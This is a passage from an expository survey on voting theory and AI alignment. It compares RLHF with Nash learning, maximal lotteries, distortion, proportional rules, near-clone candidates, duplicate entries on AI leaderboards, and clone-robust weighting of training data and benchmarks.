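| 3 | blue, red, green |

A majority of people rank blue first, but red gets the highest reward because it wins 7 pairwise comparisons, while blue wins 6 and green wins 2. If people compare every pair equally often, the fitted model predicts that 58% of them prefer red to blue, but only 40% do.

The error is a case of teaming. Everyone ranks green directly below red, so green is a clone of red. Without green, blue wins by 3 to 2.

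Real training differs from this ideal case in two ways. Many developers first reduce the judgements on each pair to a single majority label. Halpern and colleagues note that the scores then follow Copeland's rule, which would choose blue here, but crowding can change its result. A real reward model must also score all answers with one set of parameters. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a reward model whose scores are a linear function of an answer's features can rank one answer above another even when everyone prefers the second.

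### A game between two models

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaced the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and estimates P(y ≻ y′), the probability that a random person prefers y to y′. It can therefore represent cycles, and with perfect data its estimates don't depend on which pairs people compared. A reward model's scores do depend on those pairs, so developers may have to refit the reward model whenever training changes the kind of answers the language model gives.

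Training then becomes a game between two language models, π and π′. Each writes an answer to the same prompt, and the payoff to π is P(π ≻ π′), the probability that a random person prefers its answer. The goal is the π that does best against its most damaging opponent. Munos and colleagues also charge each player for leaving the reference model:

P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π′, μ).

For any τ above zero, this game has exactly one equilibrium. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, approaches it through a form of self-play, in which the model competes against a version of itself. One step works as follows:

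1. Build an opponent by mixing the current model with the reference model. Its probability for each answer is proportional to π(y)^(1−ητ) μ(y)^(ητ), where η is the size of the step.
2. Find each answer's probability of beating an answer from this opponent.
3. Multiply the opponent's probability for y by e^(η P(y ≻ opponent)), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. The result is the new model.

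With suitably shrinking steps, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and Nash-MD's latest model is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) after T steps, so the latest model converges. In ordinary self-play, the models can circle around an equilibrium, as the urn without mutations did, so that only the average of all past models converges. Nash-MD's convergence is useful because storing many versions of a large language model takes a lot of memory. The constant pull towards the reference model has a similar effect to mutations in the urn.

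A language model has too many possible answers to update one by one, so the developers draw one answer from the current model and one from the opponent. They make the first answer more likely if its estimated probability of winning exceeds one half by more than the penalty, and less likely otherwise.

An example with three answers and three types of people shows how the results differ from those of RLHF. The first type prefers answer 2 to answer 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, the third prefers 3 to 2, and each type is indifferent between the other pairs. If the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the equilibrium without a penalty gives answers 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%. RLHF with a very small penalty gives answer 1 almost every time. If the types change to 36%, 32% and 32%, the equilibrium moves only to 32%, 32% and 36%, but RLHF switches to answer 2.

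### When the solution is exactly a maximal lottery

The payoff P(y ≻ y′) equals one half plus half the majority margin, so it gives the same equilibrium strategies as the margin. For one prompt with finitely many possible answers and no penalty, the solution of Nash learning is therefore exactly a maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove this by treating every text up to some maximum length as a candidate. Their theorem also covers people who are indifferent between two answers, as long as they choose each with equal probability. The order on the screen should be random because some people tend to pick whichever answer comes first.

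With a penalty, the solution also depends on the reference model. Suppose there are two answers, A and B, and 60% of people prefer A. The maximal lottery always gives A. In the penalised game, the odds of A against B are the reference model's odds multiplied by e^(0.1/τ). With τ = 0.1, A's probability is 73% if the reference model gives each answer half the time, and 23% if it gives A only 10% of the time. As τ approaches zero, A's probability approaches 1 in both cases.

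The properties of maximal lotteries therefore carry over only approximately to a real language model, and only if the penalty is small, the preference model is accurate and training gets close to the equilibrium.

### Experiments

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They asked it for its favourite colour and trained it on 2,048 comparisons from simulated people. They trained one copy with RLHF and another with Self-Play Preference Optimization, a method by Gokul Swamy and colleagues in the same family as Nash learning.

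| Simulated people | RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| The five above | almost always red | almost always blue |
| The same five, without green | almost always blue | almost always blue |
| Three people in Condorcet's cycle | always green | about a third each |

In the cycle, green won under RLHF only because of chance variation in training. The first two rows test independence of clones, since green is a clone of red. Maura-Rivero and colleagues present them as evidence that maximal lotteries have a stronger property, independence of irrelevant alternatives. The experiment confirms that the training can find the equilibrium when a single prompt has three one-word answers, a much easier case than open conversation.

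Munos and colleagues tried a more realistic task, summarising texts, with the large language model PaLM 2 as the judge. They varied the opponent from the current model alone to the reference model alone. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, a 2024 paper on related methods, describes this as a trade-off, because the equilibrium may be more robust but staying near the original data may also have some benefit. A mixture of the two opponents worked best. With a weight of one eighth on the reference model, the trained model's summaries beat those of an RLHF model 59.8% of the time and those of a model trained by pure self-play 59.2% of the time. Against the RLHF model, the self-play model won 48.9% of the time and the model trained against the fixed reference model won 14.8%. Munos and colleagues warn that these results do not show which approach is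 better, because the RLHF model learned from a reward model and the others from a preference model, and the two may differ in quality.

There is little evidence that companies use this kind of training at scale. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) cites three studies that applied self-play methods of this kind to large language models with strong results. These studies suggest that the training is practical but don't establish that any company uses it for its main products.

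### How useful are the answers on average?

People's choices between two answers reveal little about how much better they find one than the other. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how much average usefulness a training method can lose as a result. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and assume that a user prefers x to y with probability

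1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))).

The parameter β, an inverse temperature, measures how reliably people choose what is better for them. At β = 5, a user picks an answer with utility 1 over one with utility 0 in 99.3% of cases, but picks the better of two answers whose utilities differ by 0.1 in only 62%. Distortion is again a worst-case ratio, here of the best achievable average utility to the trained model's average utility.

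The distortion of Nash learning is

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.53 for β = 5 and close to β/2 for larger values. The proof needs two facts. First, the equilibrium wins at least half its comparisons against any other model, including the one with the highest average utility. Second, although the curve that turns utilities into choices is not straight, it lies between straight lines. If U(x) is the average utility of x, these lines give

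P(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≤ β(U(x)/4 − ℓ U(y)), where ℓ = (1/β) · (1/(1 + e^(−β)) − 1/2).

Let x be the equilibrium's answer and y the best model's answer. The left side is at least zero on average over both answers, so the best model's average utility is at most 1/(4ℓ) times the equilibrium's. This ratio is the distortion above.

No method can do better if each user makes only one comparison. In one example, β = 5 and one of many possible answers is special. About 20% of users have utility 1 for the special answer and 0 for all others. The remaining 80% have utility 0 for the special answer and 0.1 for each of the others. The minority almost always chooses the special answer, while the majority chooses against it only 62% of the time, so every pair of answers ties. The comparisons therefore don't show which answer is special, although its average utility is about 0.20 and every other answer's is 0.08.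 Gölz and colleagues bring the ratio of these averages arbitrarily close to 2.53 by changing the numbers slightly.

RLHF does worse in this analysis. Without a limit on how far the model can move from the reference model, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about β and at most about β²/4 when β is large. With a limit, it can grow exponentially with β. For example, suppose nearly all comparisons involve an answer c that most users love but the reference model hardly ever gives. Most users also slightly like a, and a tiny minority loves b. Because of this minority, b can beat c slightly more often than a does, so b gets a higher reward than a. The limit keeps c rare, and training favors b over a, although a is far more useful on average. Nash learning keeps its guarantee here, compared with the best model that is equally close to the reference model.

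*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces the exponential loss to the mismatch in such examples between the answers that people compare and those that the reference model gives. The paper studies RLHF with capped rewards and measures the mismatch by B, a bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability in the comparisons and its probability under the reference model. In a representative range of penalties, distortion grows roughly like βB. Without a mismatch, it is proportional to β, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor.

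RLHF is therefore a reasonable way to maximise average utility if developers collect comparisons on answers from the reference model. Nash learning's guarantee has a better constant and holds whichever pairs people compare. Both guarantees concern the average over all users, so a particular group can fare much worse. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) addresses guarantees for groups.

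### When a bare majority decides every answer

A maximal lottery can leave the same large minority with nothing every time. RLHF and Nash learning can do the same when the penalty is small. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, add that a tiny change in opinion can reverse the model's behaviour when two answers are nearly tied.

One proposed requirement is that each answer's probability be at least some fixed fraction of the share of people who like it best. No method can guarantee this and also always give the Condorcet winner, because every other answer would then have zero probability, even if some people like it best. Random dictatorship is perfectly proportional, but it can't be carried out with pairwise data alone. For example, every pair ties if half the people rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair also ties if half rank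 them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, but A is the favourite of half the people in the first case and of nobody in the second.

Kim and colleagues therefore use an upper limit on the share of people who rank each answer first. If only 40% of people prefer red to blue, at most 40% can have red as their favourite. The limit for an answer y, written u(y), is the lowest share of votes that y receives against any rival. Their rule makes each answer's probability proportional to u(y). In the colour example, u is 0.4 for red, 0.6 for blue and 0 for green, so the model answers red 40% of the time and blue 60%. This matches the shares of first choices exactly, but in general the match is only approximate.

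But the rule is not independent of clones. Suppose blue gets a clone, which half the people rank just above blue and half just below. Blue and its clone now each have a u of 0.5, and red's probability falls from 40% to 29%. With ten evenly matched versions of blue, red's probability falls to about 7%. Under random dictatorship, it would stay at 40%.

Kim and colleagues tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The last column shows the lowest ratio, over all films, between a film's probability and its share of first places:

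| Method | Win rate against a random film | Lowest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 |
| Proportional rule | 59.9% | 0.49 |

An adjustable version of the rule ranges from proportional shares to majority rule. At the majority end it becomes the minimax rule, which Tideman had shown to be vulnerable to cycles among clones. Kim and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, to name a favourite among ten colours. The proportional version's answers beat the original model's 62% of the time, compared with 86% for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common shortcut for RLHF. The proportional version still gave some groups far less than their share, with a lowest ratio of 0.09, but DPO's lowest ratio was zero.

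### Several answers instead of one

Cai and Zheng keep the idea of an equilibrium but let the model write k answers, and the user picks a favourite. With ordinary Nash learning, the extra answers may be useless. If 60% of people prefer A to B, the model writes A every time, and the other 40% never see B, however many answers they request.

In a game with k + 1 players, each player submits one answer and wins if a random user prefers it to all the others. If all players use the same lottery in equilibrium, k draws from it form a stable lottery, which is also used to prove the theorems about small committees. For any given rival answer, the user therefore likes at least one of the k draws at least as much with probability at least k/(k + 1). No method can guarantee a higher probability in general.

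In the example with a 60% majority, the stable lottery for k = 2 described earlier gives B a probability of 20%, so a pair of answers includes B 36% of the time.

Adding players is not enough to preserve diversity. In a similar game by Wu and colleagues, each player's payoff is its average head-to-head win rate against the other players. The ordinary Nash solution is also an equilibrium of that game, so the model may still give only the majority's answer.

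Self-play is not generally guaranteed to reach an equilibrium with more than two players. Cai and Zheng therefore also describe a two-player zero-sum game whose solution is just as good, and prove that self-play converges there. The method works best when users see several answers, or when another program can predict which one they would pick. If a model trained for k answers gives only one, the guarantee falls to 1/(k + 1), compared with one half for ordinary Nash learning.

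## What happens when the copies are only nearly alike?

The guarantee against clones no longer applies if even one voter ranks another candidate between the copies, which is almost certain in a large electorate. With maximal lotteries, two such voters in a hundred can change the likely winner.

### Two voters in a hundred

Suppose A runs against B, and then A′, a candidate much like A, joins the race. Of 100 voters, 98 rank A and A′ next to each other, with 49 placing the pair above B and 49 placing it below. Of these 98, 80 prefer A′ to A and 18 prefer A to A′. The other two voters rank A first, B second and A′ third.

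Without A′, A beats B by 51 votes to 49 and wins with certainty. With A′ in the race, the majorities form a cycle:

- A beats B by 51 to 49, a margin of 2.
- B beats A′ by 51 to 49, a margin of 2.
- A′ beats A by 80 to 20, a margin of 60.

Each candidate's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the probabilities of A, A′ and B are in the ratio 2 : 2 : 60. A and A′ each win with probability 1/32, and B wins with probability 15/16. Adding A′ therefore raises B's chance from zero to almost 94%.

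If the last two voters had ranked the candidates A, A′, B instead, both A and A′ would have beaten B by 2 votes. A′ would have been the Condorcet winner, and its margin of 60 over A would only have decided which of the two clones won. When B beats A′, however, there is a cycle in which A beats B, B beats A′, and A′ beats A, and that margin of 60 determines B's probability.

The jump also requires a near-tie between A and the outsider, B. A voter who ranks A and A′ side by side adds the same amount to both candidates' margins over B. A voter who ranks B between them changes the difference between those margins by 2, so two such voters can make the margins differ by at most 4 votes. If A had beaten B by more than that, A′ would have beaten B as well, and B would still have had no chance of being chosen.

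The loss in votes is small, because out of every hundred voters, only two more prefer A to B than prefer B to A. But candidates care about winning, and B's supporters would have a good reason to nominate A′.

A larger electorate does not prevent this. Suppose that two of a million voters rank A, B, A′, half of the rest rank A′, A, B, and the other half rank B, A′, A. A′ now beats A by 999,996 votes, while A still beats B by 2 and B still beats A′ by 2, so B wins with probability 99.9996%.

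Random dictatorship has no such jump. In the election with 100 voters, 49 rank B first, so B has a 49% chance of winning with or without A′. When one of two near-clones withdraws, each ballot that ranked it first passes to its second choice. That choice can be an outsider only if the ballot separates the pair, so the outsiders' chances change by no more than the share of voters who separate the pair.

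### Two ways to measure nearness

In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure measures how close two candidates are to being clones in two ways:

- They are α-deletion clones if at most a share α of the voters rank someone between them.
- They are β-swap clones if the number of candidates between them, averaged over all voters, is at most β.

In the election with 100 voters, α and β are both 0.02 for A and A′, but they can differ greatly. Suppose there are 100 candidates, and nine of ten voters rank two of them next to each other, while the tenth ranks one of the two first and the other last. Then α is 0.1 and β is 9.8.

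Delemazure first asked that either near-clone could withdraw without affecting the outsiders, with the remaining one winning exactly when one of the two had won before. No rule that follows the majority with two candidates can guarantee this, however small α is. His proof uses 2k + 1 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| k | A, B, C |
| k | C, B, A |
| 1 | A, C, B |

B and C are exact clones, and only one voter ranks C between A and B. If A wins and withdraws, its near-clone B should win, but C beats B by one vote. If B wins and withdraws, its clone C should win, but A beats C. If C wins and withdraws, its clone B should win, but A beats B. Being near-clones is also not transitive, since A is close to B and B is close to C, but 2k voters rank B between A and C.

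This requirement is arguably too strict, because a few voters may strongly prefer one near-clone to the other. Delemazure therefore also considered a weaker one, which requires only that at least one of the two can withdraw without changing whether the pair wins or which outsiders win. With four or more candidates, STV, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule all fail even this for every α above zero. In his example for ranked pairs, A and B are near-clones and A wins, but D wins if A withdraws and C wins if B withdraws. Only 13 voters separate A from B, however large the electorate is.

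With three candidates and a single winner, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule always meet the weaker requirement, and STV meets it if α is at most 1/3. Any rule that elects Condorcet winners also meets it whenever a Condorcet winner exists, because at least one of the near-clones loses and can be removed without changing the result. But the weaker requirement is lenient. In the election with 100 voters, the maximal lottery comes close to meeting it, since removing A instead of A′ only raises B's probability from 15/16 to 1.

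For rules that use lotteries, Delemazure suggests a different requirement, that a near-clone's withdrawal should change the probabilities by no more than some function of α, but he leaves the question open. The election with a million voters shows that maximal lotteries cannot meet this requirement with any function that shrinks to zero as α does. Under random dictatorship, the withdrawal changes outsiders' probabilities by at most α.

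### Near-clones in real ballots

To find out how often the problem arises, Delemazure examined three collections of rankings:

- In 1,070 local elections in Scotland, there was not a single pair of exact clones, although parties often ran several candidates. On average, 24% of voters separated the closest pair. Of the 664 pairs that at most a fifth of the voters separated, 99.4% belonged to the same party.
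- In 48 figure skating competitions with seven to nine judges, 46% had exact clones. With so few judges, who often agree, this is unsurprising.
- In 2,581 small groups, five people ranked four statements that a language model had written to sum up the group's views. Exact clones appeared in 36.5% of the groups, compared with 17.3% when a simulation drew the rankings at random.

He then removed candidates and recounted. The first two columns show how often a rule met the strict requirement for pairs that some voters, but at most a fifth, separated. The last column shows the share of Scottish elections in which no losing candidate's withdrawal would have changed the result:

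| Rule | Near-clones, Scotland | Near-clones, small groups | Losers, Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|
| STV | 94% | 85% | 93% |
| Ranked pairs | 94% | 83% | 98% |
| Borda | 84% | 71% | 84% |
| Plurality | 84% | 73% | 68% |

The rules that are unaffected by exact clones also did better with near-clones, and they did better the closer the pair was. In the skating competitions, every rule passed for every pair of near-clones, mostly because there was a clear winner. The Scottish figures cover only voters who ranked every candidate, and those voters may not be typical.

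Delemazure did not test maximal lotteries, but their results in Scotland would probably have been similar to those of ranked pairs, because both methods elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. An election like the one with 100 voters requires both a near-tie with an outsider and a lopsided contest between the two near-copies. That combination is presumably rare unless someone arranges it.

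### How hard is it to find near-clones?

One could try to merge near-clones before counting the votes. Tideman rejected such a step even for exact clones, because it makes results change abruptly. It also requires finding the groups, which can be hard. Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Imperfect Clones in Elections*, study three definitions:

- Approximate clones are a group with at most q outsiders between its highest and lowest members on any ballot.
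- Independent clones are a group whose members at least w voters rank consecutively. Different groups may rely on different voters.
- Subelection clones are groups that the same w voters all rank consecutively.

A program can easily find independent clones by taking every stretch of consecutive candidates on every ballot and counting how many other voters also rank those candidates next to each other. But deciding whether a group of approximate clones of a given size exists is NP-hard.

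If q is small, however, a search is manageable. The first step is to guess the highest and lowest members of the group on one ballot, which leaves at most q intruders between them. Whenever another voter spreads the remaining candidates too widely, either the highest or the lowest of them on that ballot must be an intruder, so the next step is to try removing each. This takes at most m(q + 1)2^q guesses for m candidates, or 640 for 20 candidates and q = 3.

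Dividing all the candidates into a limited number of clone groups is harder. Exact clones have a fast method. For approximate and independent clones, the problem is easy if groups have at most two members but NP-hard if they can have three. For subelection clones, it is NP-hard even if groups have at most two members, although Faliszewski and colleagues give a method that works well when there are few voters.

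### Extra entries on AI leaderboards

On an AI leaderboard, even exact copies of a model get slightly different scores because each copy gets its own votes. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that this alone can make copying advantageous. They assume that the Bradley-Terry model describes all users correctly, so their result does not depend on the teaming that arises when users disagree.

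A developer who enters a second copy gets another chance at a lucky run of votes. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters two copies and the others still enter one, that developer's chance rises to 2/11, or 18%. With ten copies, it rises to 10/19, or 53%.

A new copy also changes everyone's scores by adding an opponent, which can help or hurt its developer. This effect shrinks as the number of votes per pair grows. Hays and colleagues proved that, with enough models and enough votes per pair, an additional copy helps the developer if the model has a real chance of coming first on some list that matters to the developer, such as the list of open-weight models, and there is also a real chance that none of the developer's models comes first.

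The leading models are close in strength, so luck matters in ranking them. On Arena (formerly LMArena), the top model beat the 20th-place model only 58% of the time. In an earlier experiment there by Singh and colleagues, identical copies ranked several places apart, although their margins of error overlapped.

To estimate the possible gains, Hays and colleagues treated Arena's scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true quality and simulated new votes. They gave one model at a time between one and five copies and recorded the best rank among them:

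- With one extra copy, some models rose by seven or more places.
- The largest average gains, about eight places, were on the lists for coding, expert questions and longer conversations, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models.
- The gains were much smaller on the main text list, which had more votes per pair.
- The best and worst models gained almost nothing. The models that benefited most were those whose scores were close to many others.

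These figures measure an opportunity. They do not show how many developers have used it.

Independence of clones does not solve this problem by itself, because luck in the votes turns exact copies into near-clones. Robust lotteries ignore variants that do no better than the original against any opponent, but a lucky copy appears to do better than the original. In the simulations in *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026), adding eight slightly altered copies to a field of eight agents generally made the estimated rankings less accurate, though sixteen agents are also harder to rank than eight.

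Hays and colleagues propose a mechanism called You-Rank-We-Rank, in which each developer ranks their own models. Arena would fit the scores as usual. If a model then scored higher than one its developer ranked above it, Arena would lower its score to match. Suppose a developer enters two copies and ranks the first above the second. If the first scores 1,400 and the second 1,420, the second drops to 1,400. If the first scores 1,420 and the second 1,400, nothing changes. In both cases the developer's best score is the first copy's score, so the second copy doesn't give the developer another chance at a high score by luck.

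Hays and colleagues proved that, with enough models and votes, a developer can gain very little by doing anything other than entering each distinct model once. In the simulations, the average gain from copying was about zero, although a few models still rose by up to about two places. The overall ranking also became more accurate, unless the developers made many mistakes in ranking their own models.

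Developers don't always benefit from ranking their own models honestly. Suppose a developer's closed model is slightly better than their open one, but only the open one could top a list. If they rank the closed model first and it scores low by chance, the open model's score drops too. One remedy is to correct the scores separately within each list, but then two models may appear in a different order on different lists. Another is to use developers' rankings only when the margins of error overlap.

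The proof assumes that all models enter at the same time. On a real leaderboard, a developer could add copies one by one, ranking each new copy above the previous ones, until one did well.

### Near-copies in training data

Near-copies are also common in the data used to train language models. Halpern and colleagues explain that the number of versions of an answer in a dataset depends on how developers sample and filter answers as much as on what people prefer. The score a reward model gives an answer should not change just because the dataset contains more paraphrases of a competing answer.

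Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, turn this into a definition. They describe each answer by a list of numbers, so that any two answers have a distance, and assume that nobody's opinion changes much between answers that are close together. A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for every set of answers and every δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding an answer x′ within ε of an existing answer x has these effects:

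- The score of every existing answer changes by at most δ.
- The scores of x and x′ differ by at most δ.

The definition applies only when the data show the true win rates, because otherwise even a copy of an existing answer can add useful information.

The standard way of fitting a reward model fails, because it orders answers by their average win rate, as Borda's rule does. In the counterexample, 40% of people rank three answers A, B, C, another 30% rank them C, A, B, and the remaining 30% rank them B, C, A. They choose somewhat randomly, picking the better of two adjacent answers ten times out of eleven. The table adds up each answer's win rates, counting one half against itself:

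| Answer | Without a copy | With a copy of C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| B | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| C | 1.41 | 1.91 |

B wins 64% of comparisons with C, while A wins only 45%, so adding a second C puts B ahead of A. The majorities form a cycle, and the maximal lottery gives A and C about 42.5% each and B about 15%. A copy of C would share C's 42.5% and leave the probabilities of A and B unchanged.

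Developers could combine the data for exact copies before training. Combining the data for near-copies doesn't meet the definition, because the scores could jump when two answers became just similar enough to count as one.

Procaccia and colleagues instead weight the answers. An answer's weight is the share of the space of all possible answers that is closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. The training formula then multiplies each comparison by the weights of both answers. In their illustration, the space is a square with answers at three of its corners:

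| Answer | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the near-copy | – | 0.395 |

The near-copy takes most of its weight from its neighbour at (1, 1), and the other two weights change little. The pair also has almost the same win rates as the original answer, so the training formula as a whole barely changes. As the near-copy moves closer to the original, the score changes shrink to zero, as the definition requires. If the answers are spread evenly over the space, the method is the same as the standard one.

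To test the method, Procaccia and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to describe Paris with a focus on food, art or romance. The same model then made 1,000 comparisons while playing three types of people, whose tastes formed the same cycle as in the counterexample, with romance as A, art as B and food as C. A second dataset added descriptions focused on restaurants, which are near-copies of the food descriptions.

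With standard training, romance had the highest average score in the first dataset and art in the second. With the weights, the average scores hardly changed. The experiment shows that the problem can occur with real text and a trained neural network. But the judges were simulated and their tastes were chosen to form a cycle, and Procaccia and colleagues say the results do not show how common the problem is in practice.

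Their theory also assumes many comparisons for every pair of answers, whereas a real dataset may use each answer only once. They suggest grouping similar answers first, but this again requires someone to decide which answers count as similar.

### Weights for benchmark tasks

In the table of weights, the near-copy has almost sixteen times the weight of its neighbour, although the two are close together. This does little harm in training, where both answers have similar win rates. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, consider such a gap a flaw when the weights decide how much each task counts in a benchmark. Someone could take nearly all the weight from an existing task by adding slightly different tasks around it.

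The method draws a ball of radius r around each task. Each point inside any ball counts as one vote, split equally among all tasks within distance r of that point. A task's weight is its share of the total vote. For example, two tasks on a line at 0 and 5, with r = 1, each have a weight of 1/2. If we add a task at 5.1, the tasks at 5 and 5.1 get 25.6% each, and the task at 0 keeps 48.8%. If all tasks were weighted equally, the weight of the task at 0 would drop to 33.3%.

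Berriaud and Wattenhofer proved that this method gives similar tasks similar weights, gives every task a positive weight, and hardly changes the weights of tasks farther than 2r from an added near-copy. The combined weight of a group of near-copies can still change. They also showed that no method can always keep this combined weight steady while giving symmetrically placed tasks equal weights and similar tasks similar weights.

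The full set of proofs works for ordinary straight-line distance. With distance along a grid of streets, for example, the method can give symmetrically placed tasks different weights. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026) study the problem for arbitrary distances in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*.

### What each remedy has to assume

| Remedy | What it needs to know | Main weakness |
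|---|---|---|
| Clone-independent voting rule | only the ballots | no guarantee once a voter separates the copies |
| Merging near-clones before the count | a limit for "near" | results jump at the limit, and groups can be hard to find |
| You-Rank-We-Rank | who made each model, and the makers' rankings | developers can add copies one at a time |
| Weighted reward training | a distance between answers and the space of possible answers | neighbours can have very different weights |
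| Ball-based benchmark weights | a distance between tasks and a radius | the radius decides which tasks count as similar |

You-Rank-We-Rank is the only one of the last four that does not require judging how similar the models are. This is useful because a leaderboard's operators usually cannot inspect the models, and a developer could disguise a copy with small changes. The method does require knowing which models come from the same developer, so a developer could get around it by entering copies under another company's name.

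Both weighting methods depend on a measure of distance that must be supplied separately. For text, Procaccia and colleagues used a program that turns each answer into a list of numbers. Such a program may place two answers close together even when a word such as "not" reverses the meaning. The assumption that people judge neighbouring answers alike then fails, and opposing answers are weighted as if they repeated each other. Someone who wants to flood a dataset can also look for paraphrases that the program places far apart, so that they are not weighted as repetition.
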